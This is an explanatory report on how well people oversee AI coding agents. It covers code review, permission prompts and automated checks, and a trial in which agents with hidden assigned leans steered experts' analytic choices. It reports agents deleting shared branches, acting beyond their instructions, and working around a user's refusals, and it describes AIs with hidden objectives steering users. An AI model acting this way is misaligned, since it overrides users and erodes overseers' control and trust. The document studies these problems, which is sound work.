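| They tested a real risk, but not the one that had gone wrong | 5 |
| They got a result that exposed the fault and didn't recognise it | 5 |
| They recognised the fault but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

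In 34 of the 43 misses, the person never produced any diagnostic evidence. If told to run more checks, they would probably have run more of the same general kind.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide to whether they had caught a defect than their confidence was, but only when compared with their usual rating. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. People also spent almost twice as long on tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), and for more of that time they weren't typing. They may have been reading or thinking, so a company would learn very little about its reviewers by measuring how much they type.

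The 39% isn't an estimate of how often professionals miss faults at work. The tasks were short, and one participant admitted to putting in less effort because they felt low-stakes. But participants also saw their results after the first round, an advantage developers seldom have at work, and some began to suspect traps. The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checking in the second round, but their checks exposed the fault more often, and they more often understood what they saw.

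### Does checking wear off?

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, including students and working professionals. Several said they checked less as the AI kept succeeding. One examined its work at first and then decided, "I can offload this." Another watched YouTube while the agent worked. A visible mistake could bring their attention back. When an AI cited an article that didn't exist, one user said it "snapped me out of it".

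This renewed attention may be brief. In the experiment, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. But only six people contributed to the second figure. Across all tasks, people did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one (40% and 39%).

More data comes from open-source projects, where anyone can see the reviews. Developers usually submit code as a pull request, a proposed change that others can discuss before someone merges it into the project. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of the period to 36.8% in the second. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the average number of comments on specific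 lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79, although the pull requests hadn't become smaller. In the same projects, approvals of human-written code fell over roughly the same months.

Comments fell as approvals rose, which is the main reason Yu and colleagues think reviewers were getting used to approving. This is weak evidence, because a reviewer who finds fewer problems will write fewer comments and approve more often, however closely they read. The agents were updated during the study, so their code may have improved, but the researchers did not measure whether it did.

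*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) used the same collection of pull requests but came to a different conclusion. The study followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after agents arrived, and compared them with 228 developers in projects without agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, so Awan attributes the shift to wider changes in software development.

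Awan also found that pull request descriptions were 76.8% longer after agents arrived, and that all three measures of testing improved by smaller amounts. The amount of coding work stayed about the same. This is evidence against the idea that agents make developers careless, but it is weakened by the fact that AI can write descriptions and tests too. A longer description may mean that a developer took more care or that an agent wrote at length, and earlier experiments suggest readers will find it persuasive either way.

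The two studies reach different conclusions about whether looser review is linked to agents. Awan's provides stronger evidence because it has a separate control group, whereas the human-written code that Yu and colleagues used for comparison came from the same projects and became scarce towards the end. But developers in Awan's control projects may have used AI in ways that weren't recorded as agent activity, so AI could still have contributed to the wider trend. Repeated success plausibly makes people check less carefully, and people report that it does, but nobody has yet clearly distinguished this effect from a reasonable response to better code.

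### How experienced developers oversee agents

Most of the people in Dissanayake's experiment were intermediate programmers doing set exercises. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports interviews from July and August 2025 with 17 developers who used agents for their jobs, 12 of them at Microsoft. These developers began overseeing the agents well before there was any code to review.

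Some developers set limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent must never delete or a file of standing instructions about the project. They drafted a plan with the agent, broke the work into small pieces and sometimes wrote the few crucial lines themselves. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, perhaps because the pieces were small enough to finish quickly. They reviewed the result afterwards, and talked about this step the most. One developer working on a large shared system read and approved "every single line" because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

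*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) also found that experienced developers kept control of their agents rather than "vibe coding", which means trusting the AI instead of reviewing its code carefully. The study was based on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 experienced developers.

Even careful developers need shortcuts, because they have to understand code they didn't write and review it again after each correction. Four shortcuts came up in the interviews. The paper didn't test how often any of them fails, so the conditions for failure given below are inferred partly from what developers said and partly from how the faults arise.

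| Shortcut | When it holds | When it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's plan is a faithful account of its work | The task is short and the plan settles the important decisions | The agent drifts from the plan, or the plan is too vague to rule out a wrong reading |
| Passing tests prove the code is correct | The tests cover every requirement, and someone has confirmed that they can fail | The tests leave out a requirement, or repeat the code's misunderstanding of it |
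| A quick look will reveal problems | The problem is large, such as a missing file or an unnecessary function | The fault is one wrong symbol in a plausible line |
| The agent can be trusted on unfamiliar ground | The problem has a standard solution and mistakes are easy to undo | The reviewer wouldn't recognise a mistake, and it matters |

Trusting the plan saves a lot of reading. One developer said he looked at the plan, objected to anything he disliked and ignored what the agent did in between. That may be fine on a small task, but another developer had seen an agent on a long task make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and decide differently elsewhere in the project. Even an accurate plan can be no help to a reviewer. For example, "Process charges, refunds and cancellations" is a fair description of the faulty function above.

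The shortcut of relying on tests is easier to defend. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the product's designers wanted. He's right, but oversight would then depend entirely on the tests, and agents increasingly write those too.

People are poor judges of tests written by AI. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali et al., 2026) reports a study in which 86 Python programmers judged whether AI-written assertions were correct. An assertion is a line of code stating what must be true of a function's result. The programmers were right on 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what they would have scored by guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Explanations in plain English didn't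 help overall, and poor explanations left people more confident than no explanation. The assertions were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Current models would presumably make fewer mistakes, but that wouldn't make people better at spotting the ones that remain.

A reviewer can find out whether a test works without judging it by eye. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), the person directing the agent said, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." Instead, a fault was recreated on purpose to confirm that the test failed. For the supplier function, the programmer would first run the refund test on the faulty version. If it passed, it would not be detecting the fault. This method only works for faults that someone has thought of, but it makes a passing test evidence that those faults are absent.

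Developers had less basis for judging code outside their expertise. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had learned within the past month. He reviewed every line and "they looked legit". Another gave the same request to two different agents and felt safer when they agreed. The value of that agreement depends on the information the agents have. In a small set of experiments reported in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI reviewer found all five textbook bugs on every attempt. Other bugs could only be recognized with knowledge of a particular field. When models had no description of what the code should do, they detected these between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on the bug and the model. Two agents that haven't been given a company's refund rules can agree on how refunds should work and both be wrong.

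Light checking also becomes more reasonable as the code gets better. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) compared agent-written programs with release-quality human-written ones by fuzz testing, which feeds a program random input to see whether it fails. The agent-written programs failed less often, so a reviewer who worries mainly about crashes has less reason to worry about them. But this kind of fuzz testing is not designed to find a function that runs without failing and returns the wrong amount.

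### Why do companies seem to review more strictly?

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found signs that companies review code more closely after adopting agents, contrary to what the laboratory results might suggest. They analysed about 300 million work events from 718 firms, using differences in when the firms adopted AI tools. After firms adopted agents, developers submitted 23% more pull requests. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. The number of issues resolved, a measure of finished work, didn't rise significantly.

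*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Most of the 239 practitioners in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reported lower initial trust in pull requests written by AI, but they checked them in much the same ways as other code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) concludes that human work later in the process absorbs much of the gain from faster coding.

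Part of the puzzle is explained by what these studies counted. They measured time, comments and requested revisions, which are measures of behavioural oversight. The people who missed silent defects in the laboratory were usually checking too. More revisions might mean that reviewers have become stricter, or that more of the code arrives with obvious faults, which people were always good at catching. A firm's reviewers could send back twice as much code as before and still miss the refunds.

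The volume of code may explain the rest of what reviewers miss. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. After the order, review was stricter in some ways and looser in others. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than comparable ones, and drew about 9% more human comments. But the share of all pull requests that got a review with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%.

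The two results fit together because the number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. For every 100 pull requests at the start there were about 310 by the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a written human comment in review | 39 | 65 |
| Without one | 61 | 245 |

By this rough calculation, people commented on more code than before, and about four times as much went through without a comment. The company filled the gap with AI reviewers, which covered about 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%. An average over only the reviews that people did would miss most of this change.

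Counting reviews can mislead in open-source projects too. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of agents' pull requests got no review, and that AI tools alone reviewed most of the others. In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, their figures imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' and 31% of the humans'. But about a quarter of people's comments on agents' code were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix something, compared with under 2% of their comments on human-written code.

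Unlike in Dissanayake's experiment, organisations can have more than one person review the same code. Suppose a second reviewer of similar ability had checked each task, and one reviewer's miss did not make the other's more likely. Based on the catch rate for each task, the share of silent defects caught by at least one reviewer would rise from 39% to about 59%. For the back-to-back classes, it would rise only from 8% to 16%. A second reviewer helps least with faults that almost nobody thinks to test for, unless that reviewer knows something the first doesn't.

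So far, there is little sign that the missed defects are doing visible damage. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers later reversed didn't go up, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. They treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. But developers only reverse a change when somebody notices a problem. The furniture company, for example, could overpay its suppliers for months before an accountant compared the refunds with the payments.

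Those measures also miss design flaws, which may take years to cause problems. Design is open-ended, so no test can pick the best option. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that coding agents consistently made projects more complex and increased the number of warnings from automated quality checks. Each pull request may have looked acceptable to its reviewer, who sees one change at a time, while the complexity builds up across hundreds.

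## How much does approving an agent's actions one by one catch?

Reviewing the finished code is too late to prevent some mistakes, such as an agent deleting the wrong files while it works. Many agents therefore show a permission prompt before certain actions, which asks the user to approve or refuse the action. People approve nearly all of these requests. In a large trial by the AI company Anthropic, most people also approved a plainly dangerous one.

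### What a permission prompt shows

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a manual mode in which it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Suppose the programmer at the furniture company tells such an agent to clear old test orders out of a database. The agent asks to run this:

```
python3 clear_orders.py
```

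To answer well, the programmer would need to know what the script does, whether it connects to the test database or the live one, how it tells test orders from real ones, and whether there is a backup. The prompt shows none of this. The programmer could read the script, but the agent may send another request a minute later.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval prompt didn't give people enough information to decide, often because it showed a command but not what the command would do to their files. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, which the paper attributes to the number of prompts and how little they explain.

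Sometimes a command is clear, but the user has to judge whether it does what they wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work in a project, and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's. Users are well placed to catch these mistakes because they know what they meant. But they have to notice that the agent misunderstood them, and the command will look related to the task even when it did.

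People may also be approving fewer actions than they think. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents and found that the agents tended either to ask very often or to leave decisions to an automated reviewer that users could barely see or control. In one case, the Claude chatbot itself approved the creation of an email draft, although that action was set to "Needs approval".

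### What an approval rate can tell

Anthropic's March post reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, reported 97%. A high approval rate doesn't mean that nobody reads the prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them, almost the same as the 100% approved by someone who never looks.

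In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions. The prompts described each action in plain language. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and approved 94.1% of the necessary actions.

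Suppose these people supervised an assistant that overreached only once in 1,000 actions. If they kept the same habits, they would approve about 94% of all prompts, almost the same as the rate for Claude Code in March, but would still stop more than half of the overreach.

The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. The agent may have improved, which could also explain the rise in approvals of agents' pull requests. Some users had also switched to automated review by August, so the two figures may cover different people and different kinds of work.

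Yan also tested whether people do better by setting rules in advance. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 overreach requests they were asked about. After adjustment, this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action. Both groups reported feeling highly in control, so feeling in control did not indicate how well they were protected.

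### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

To measure what approval catches, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers answer permission prompts from Claude Code. In each session, Anthropic replaced one prompt with one for a plainly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester stopped it. Anthropic also tested the automated check used in auto mode, where a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.

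The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the automated check stopped 937 (89%). In 800 cases only the check stopped the command, and in six cases only the tester did.

| | Check stopped it | Check let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester stopped it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little to the check. Together, the two would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check caught, but only 5% of those it missed.

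Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands in longer sessions, with the share falling from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely reason, though the testers who got through that many prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even at the higher rate, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. It ran the trial and built the check that did so well in it. It published the figures while announcing that auto mode would become the default, and it promoted the feature by citing longer runs and 25% more pull requests.

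The testers also had none of their own files to lose, and they may have assumed that nothing in a staged task could do real harm. This put L in the checking rule close to zero, so approving prompts without reading them was a reasonable way to finish the task. Developers working on their own projects have more reason to read the prompts and know more about which files matter. But the planted commands were plainly dangerous, while a real mistake may look exactly like what the user asked for. The catch rate in ordinary work could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

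Real mistakes may also be harder for the automated check to catch. In Anthropic's March test, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, so it wasn't catching the dangerous ones by blocking indiscriminately. Anthropic said then that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still recommended that people review those changes themselves. That advice seems sensible if the reviewer knows the system and reads every command, but the trial doesn't show how much such a reviewer would catch.

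The trial does help to explain why people give most prompts so little attention. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes eight seconds to answer, roughly the average in Yan's experiment. If people catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones, the prompts are worth answering only if a dangerous action would cost more than

8 / (0.001 × 0.136) ≈ 59,000 seconds

or about 16 hours of work. At a catch rate of 5%, the figure is about 44 hours. Losing a live customer database could easily cost more than that, but losing some test files wouldn't. A developer who is careful only when something valuable is within the agent's reach may therefore be making good use of their time.

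### How practitioners decide

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that software practitioners judge an agent's action by its scope, risk, familiarity and fit with the task instead of fully assessing what the agent is about to do. The researchers relied on practitioners' own accounts, interviewing 18 between June and August and then surveying 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

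Each of these is a sensible guide, but a person who follows it can still approve a bad request. The examples below come from Anthropic's incident log and Salerno's interviews, except the one about the script, which is hypothetical.

| What people go by | What the survey found | What it could let through |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 81.3% were more willing to grant access with clear limits | An agent with access to one workspace changes other projects inside it |
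| Risk | 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access | An agent reads through settings files looking for login credentials it can use |
| Familiarity | 33.6% had become less careful over time | A command the user has approved before runs a script that has since changed |
| Task fit | 67.3% were less willing if the request didn't match the task | "Clean up old branches" leads to the deletion of branches on a shared server |

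About 77% of respondents also said they checked more carefully when an agent's request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. More than half said they would never give an agent full administrator rights.

This seems to conflict with the trial, where a plainly dangerous command should have prompted this kind of caution. The testers may have cared less than people do at work. But it is also hard to be careful only about risky requests, because a person has to read a request to know that it's risky. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee said that similar requests kept coming and "after that, I stopped caring".

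These answers are self-reported and not entirely consistent. On another question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, many more than said they read the requests carefully. The participants were volunteers, recruited partly through online communities about AI agents, so they may have had stronger views on permissions than most developers.

Refusing a request may also achieve less than people expect. One interviewee turned down several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on in another way. He couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits he had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues argue that software should let users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach.

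### Why do people reject plans so much more often?

Claude Code can also write a plan for the user to approve before it edits anything. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action.

Part of the gap is arithmetic, because one plan covers many actions. Suppose a task involves 16 permission prompts and the user has a 3% chance of refusing each one, independently of the others. The chance of at least one refusal is

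1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 39%

On a task of that length, people would be as likely to object at some point during the work as to reject a plan. So the two rates can differ greatly even if people object equally often per task.

Rejecting a plan is also milder than refusing an action. In Claude Code, the user chooses "No, keep planning" and tells the agent what to change. If people reject 39% of the versions they see and continue until they accept one, the average plan needs only about 1.6 versions. These rejections look like ordinary steering, which is common in other parts of the work. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users pushed back on the agent after about 46% of their instructions, usually by asking for a correction.

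Fewer requests should also leave people with more attention for each one. The decline in Anthropic's trial supports this, but limited attention can't be the main explanation if people missed most dangerous commands even before seeing 50 prompts.

Context probably matters more. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent is going to do, so the user can compare it with what they wanted. Yan's participants, who also read plain descriptions, blocked much more than Anthropic's testers did. But they saw only 18 prompts, and more than a third of those were overreach, so the plain wording may not explain the difference. Even so, *Waypoint* (2026) reports that developers struggle to pinpoint flawed assumptions in plans that agents write as plain chat text.

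Higher stakes could make people more careful with plans, since a wrong plan can waste all the work that follows. People respond to stakes they can see. In Yan's experiment, 88% of those who decided on every action let the assistant call the airport, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical code. But in that study, developers intervened mainly when an agent departed from the task's intent, scope or direction, and such departures are easier to see in a plan than in a single command.

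Some rejections must also be a matter of taste, because software design is open-ended and a developer may turn down a sound plan in favor of another. Anthropic's figures don't separate these rejections from rejections of plans with mistakes, so the 39% doesn't measure how often people catch an error.

The evidence suggests that people reject plans more often mainly because a plan contains more to object to, in a form they can understand, and because objecting is an easy way to improve it. Experienced users also seem to focus on the overall direction of the work. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. People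 most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction.

People who are good at steering an agent may still miss a dangerous action, because the danger may not appear in the plan. For the furniture company's database, the plan might include the step "Delete test orders more than 90 days old". The programmer could read that carefully, change 90 days to 60 and approve it without learning that the script will connect to the live database. If they also choose to continue in auto mode, they may never see the command that runs the script, because the automated check will review it instead.

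## Do experts decide for themselves when an AI agent favours one option?

Experts mostly didn't decide for themselves in a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. Fifty professional analysts chose the option their AI agent favoured 86% of the time, although a coin flip had determined which option that was. The decisions were judgment calls in which either option was defensible on the evidence, so checking the work for mistakes wouldn't have revealed the agent's influence.

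Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret the results. The trial tested whether experts do make those decisions.

### Four choices and a recommendation

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of statistics to work out cause and effect, to evaluate a fictional cooperative's advice service for farmers. About 40% of the cooperative's members had signed up, and the board wanted to know whether to roll the service out to every farm or discontinue it. A rollout would be worthwhile if the service raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but the board hadn't defined productivity.

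The analysts worked with Claude Code and had to hand in an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation. For each decision, a coin flip set the agent's lean, meaning the option it favoured. The agent had hidden instructions to present the lean as its own view and make the best honest case for it. It was not to invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could drop the lean if the evidence clearly went against it. The analysts didn't know the lean was assigned.

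The table gives the options for the four analytical decisions, with agreement rates reported by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026).

| Decision | One option | The other option | Analysts who went with the lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per dollar of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Count every farm equally | Count farms in proportion to what they produce | 90% |
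| Method of comparison | Compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time (difference-in-differences) | Compare their productivity directly, after adjusting for other differences | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | The whole membership | 81% |

Both options in each row are defensible, but they answer different questions. Suppose the advice raises a farm's harvest from 5 to 5.3 tonnes per hectare and its costs from $1,000 to $1,040 per hectare. Yield per hectare rises by 6%, which is above the board's threshold, but yield per dollar rises by only 1.9%, which is below it.

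The estimate can also depend on how farms are weighted. Suppose nine small farms each gain 5%, and one large farm, which produces as much as the other nine together, gains 1%. The average gain is 4.6% if every farm counts equally and 3% if farms count by production, so the same data can support different advice. These numbers are invented, but in the trial each choice could also move the estimate by several percentage points.

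### Why 86% agreement is an effect of 72 points

Chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so it's tempting to put the agent's effect at 36 points. But the trial compared people whose agent favoured one option with people whose agent favoured the other. Call the options A and B. When the agent favoured A, about 86% of analysts chose A. When it favoured B, the 14% who went against it chose A. So

effect = 86% − 14% = 72 percentage points

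with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 83.

Another way to get there is to suppose that 72% of the choices would have followed the coin whichever way it landed. In the other 28%, the analyst would have picked the same option regardless, and the coin matched that option half the time. That gives 72 + 14, or 86% agreement. (This assumes that nobody chose against the agent just to be contrary.)

Many analysts probably had no view of their own for the agent to change. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that on 77% of decisions the agent said which option it favoured before the analyst had taken a position. On 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

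In 38 cases, though, the analyst had expressed a preference first. Analysts switched sides in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed with them and in 6% of those where it agreed. Herdağdelen and colleagues put the effect at 53 percentage points. If the agent disagreed in about half of the 38 cases, the 60% figure is imprecise because it is based on only about 20 decisions.

One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent wrote the code, then argued for a different option on two of the decisions. The analyst agreed, typing, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

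### Did the agent also decide the recommendation?

The agent's final recommendation, also set by coin flip, had a smaller effect. When the agent favoured rolling out the service, 54% of analysts recommended rolling it out, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing it. The estimated difference was 17 points (p = 0.069). If the agent's lean had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cut-off. With only about 25 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a real effect of this size.

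An agent that favoured one option also seemed to make people more willing, by 23 points, to recommend a policy that didn't fit their own estimate, but this too could be chance (p = 0.110).

Herdağdelen and colleagues warn against taking much comfort from these results. By the time the analysts made a recommendation, they had an estimate, and the board's threshold largely determined what to advise. The agent had already influenced the choices behind that estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four earlier leans alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

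The 82% figure is less certain than the 72-point effect, because the analysis was exploratory and covered at most 50 recommendations. But the explanation is plausible, since a manager who reads only the last page of such a report would see a recommendation that follows sensibly from the estimate. To find the agent's influence, they would have to ask why the analyst measured yield per hectare.

### How the analysts explained their choices

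After the task, the analysts explained in a questionnaire why they had chosen each option over the alternative, without being able to look back at their conversation with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, but 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

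Analysts' confidence did not indicate how independently they had decided. Those who followed all four of the agent's leans rated their confidence at 71 on average, compared with 73 for those who departed from at least one. The scale ran from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (would stake their professional reputation on it).

新智元 quotes the economist Alex Imas as calling this classic subliminal manipulation. That seems too strong, because the agent made its case openly. The only thing hidden from the analysts was that a coin flip had determined which option it favoured.

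The figures on analysts repeating the agent's arguments and not crediting it are also weaker evidence than they look. Anyone who works in causal inference already knows the standard arguments for difference-in-differences, so some analysts would have given them without an agent. Prior knowledge is a less likely explanation for the near-verbatim answers. As for the missing credit, people asked why they chose a method normally give a reason without saying where they heard it, and someone who learned the argument from a textbook probably wouldn't mention the textbook.

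The ownership ratings may also be partly justified. The analysts were rating the recommendation, where the agent's direct influence was weakest, and almost half of them didn't rate it as more their own.

Even so, the written explanations would mislead an auditor, who would find a competent reason for each choice and, in most reports, no sign that the reason came from an agent. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) similarly concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

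### Does expertise protect people?

Experts were bad at reporting what influenced their judgment long before AI agents existed. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had an average of seven to nine years of experience, but they anchored on the listing price as heavily as undergraduates did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the estate agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment.

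Anchoring probably explains part of what happened in Anthropic's trial, since the agent's suggestion usually came first. It can't easily explain why analysts who had already chosen a side then switched, because their own plan came first and should have been the anchor.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that neither research experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. But a study of 50 people is too small to rule out a moderate difference. The participants were also experts only in a limited sense: they had passed a test of causal inference, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert, but nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis and all were new to the subject matter. An agricultural economist who had worked with the cooperative for ten years might already have known which measure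 of productivity the board cared about.

Expertise seems to help people find errors in an AI agent's work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals with varying knowledge of data science thought aloud while working on a company's hiring assessment with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the assessment but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and finished less as a result.

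That is consistent with Anthropic's result. An expert may check a difference-in-differences analysis for errors, find none, and approve it without considering whether to use another method. People may be good at checking whether an analysis is valid but still let the agent decide which valid analysis to run.

### Persuasion or deference?

Suppose the purchasing manager's agent proposes giving defect rates double weight in the ranking of hinge suppliers. If she agrees because the agent points out that replacing a faulty hinge costs far more than buying a good one, it has persuaded her, and she could defend the ranking to her director. She is deferring to the agent if she agrees because she assumes it knows how to rank suppliers, and she could then only tell her director that the agent suggested it.

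Researchers could separate persuasion from deference by varying the quality of the argument. People who respond to reasons should follow a strong argument more often than a weak one, while people who defer should follow either. Anthropic's agent always made the best honest case it could, so we can't tell from the trial which was more common. People who repeated the agent's arguments may have been persuaded, or they may have deferred and later needed a reason to write down. The analyst who abandoned a 40-minute plan with a one-line reply seems more likely to have deferred, but may still have been convinced by the argument.

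Herdağdelen and colleagues answer that their main conclusion holds whether people were persuaded or just went along. In both cases, a coin flip determined most of the analysis, and people's own accounts often didn't reflect this. I think that's right as far as oversight is concerned.

An organisation that has an analyst review an agent's choices wants a second opinion, but an analyst who would have accepted the opposite argument just as readily provides very little of one. Most of these analysts probably would have done so, because the coin flips made the two groups comparable.

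According to the paper, the agent's influence came from "making the case for only one option". The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. A person can respond sensibly to every argument they hear and still choose the option the agent favours, because they have heard little about the alternative.

### Does it matter if both options are defensible?

Following the agent may have been reasonable. If two methods are equally good, an analyst gains nothing by deliberating between them, and accepting a suggestion saves time. In the checking rule, L is then close to zero.

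The analysts also had some reason to listen to the agent. Another 11 people did the task without it, and six of them made serious errors in method or code, compared with three of the 50 who used it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. The 11 had chosen not to use the agent and may have differed from the others in skill or effort, so the comparison doesn't show that the agent prevented the errors.

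Two options can be equally sound statistically even if one is better for the cooperative. The board should probably care about yield per hectare if land is scarce, but yield per dollar may be the better measure if its members are short of cash. An analyst who knew the cooperative's situation would have a reason to choose, and one who didn't could ask the board or report both results. The participants couldn't do much about the missing context, because the cooperative didn't exist.

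They also had little to lose, whereas in a real cooperative the farmers would bear most of the cost of an unsuitable measure.

### How well does the trial's design hold up?

The main result covers only the 50 people who used the agent. Excluding the 11 who didn't makes sense for measuring how an agent influences its users, but it overstates the influence on analysts in general if some of them wouldn't use one. If the agent's lean had no effect on those 11, the average effect across all 61 people would be 72 × 50/61, or about 59 points.

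Another weakness is that Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had begun. Researchers register plans in advance so that they can't choose a flattering analysis after seeing the data. The late registration is unlikely to explain the main result. Overall, the 50 participants followed the lean 86% of the time. Even if the first 17 had always followed it, the other 33 must have followed it about 79% of the time, which is still an effect of roughly 58 points.

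The lack of a neutral agent is more serious. Every agent in the trial favoured one of the measures, so the results show how far apart the two opposite leans pushed people, but not what people would have chosen without a push. If 90% of analysts would choose yield per hectare on their own, an agent that favoured it would change very little, and nearly all of the effect would come from agents that favoured the other measure. The 11 people who worked alone can't serve as a baseline, because they were few and weren't randomly assigned to work alone.

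Another experiment did include a neutral advisor. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people rate their options in everyday financial or emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI. The AIs with a hidden objective to promote a worse option raised the odds of people preferring one by roughly five to eight times, and most people still called them helpful. This suggests that a one-sided advisor can move people without their noticing. However, each decision had a better option by design, and the choices were about things like fitness trackers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to experts making judgment calls.

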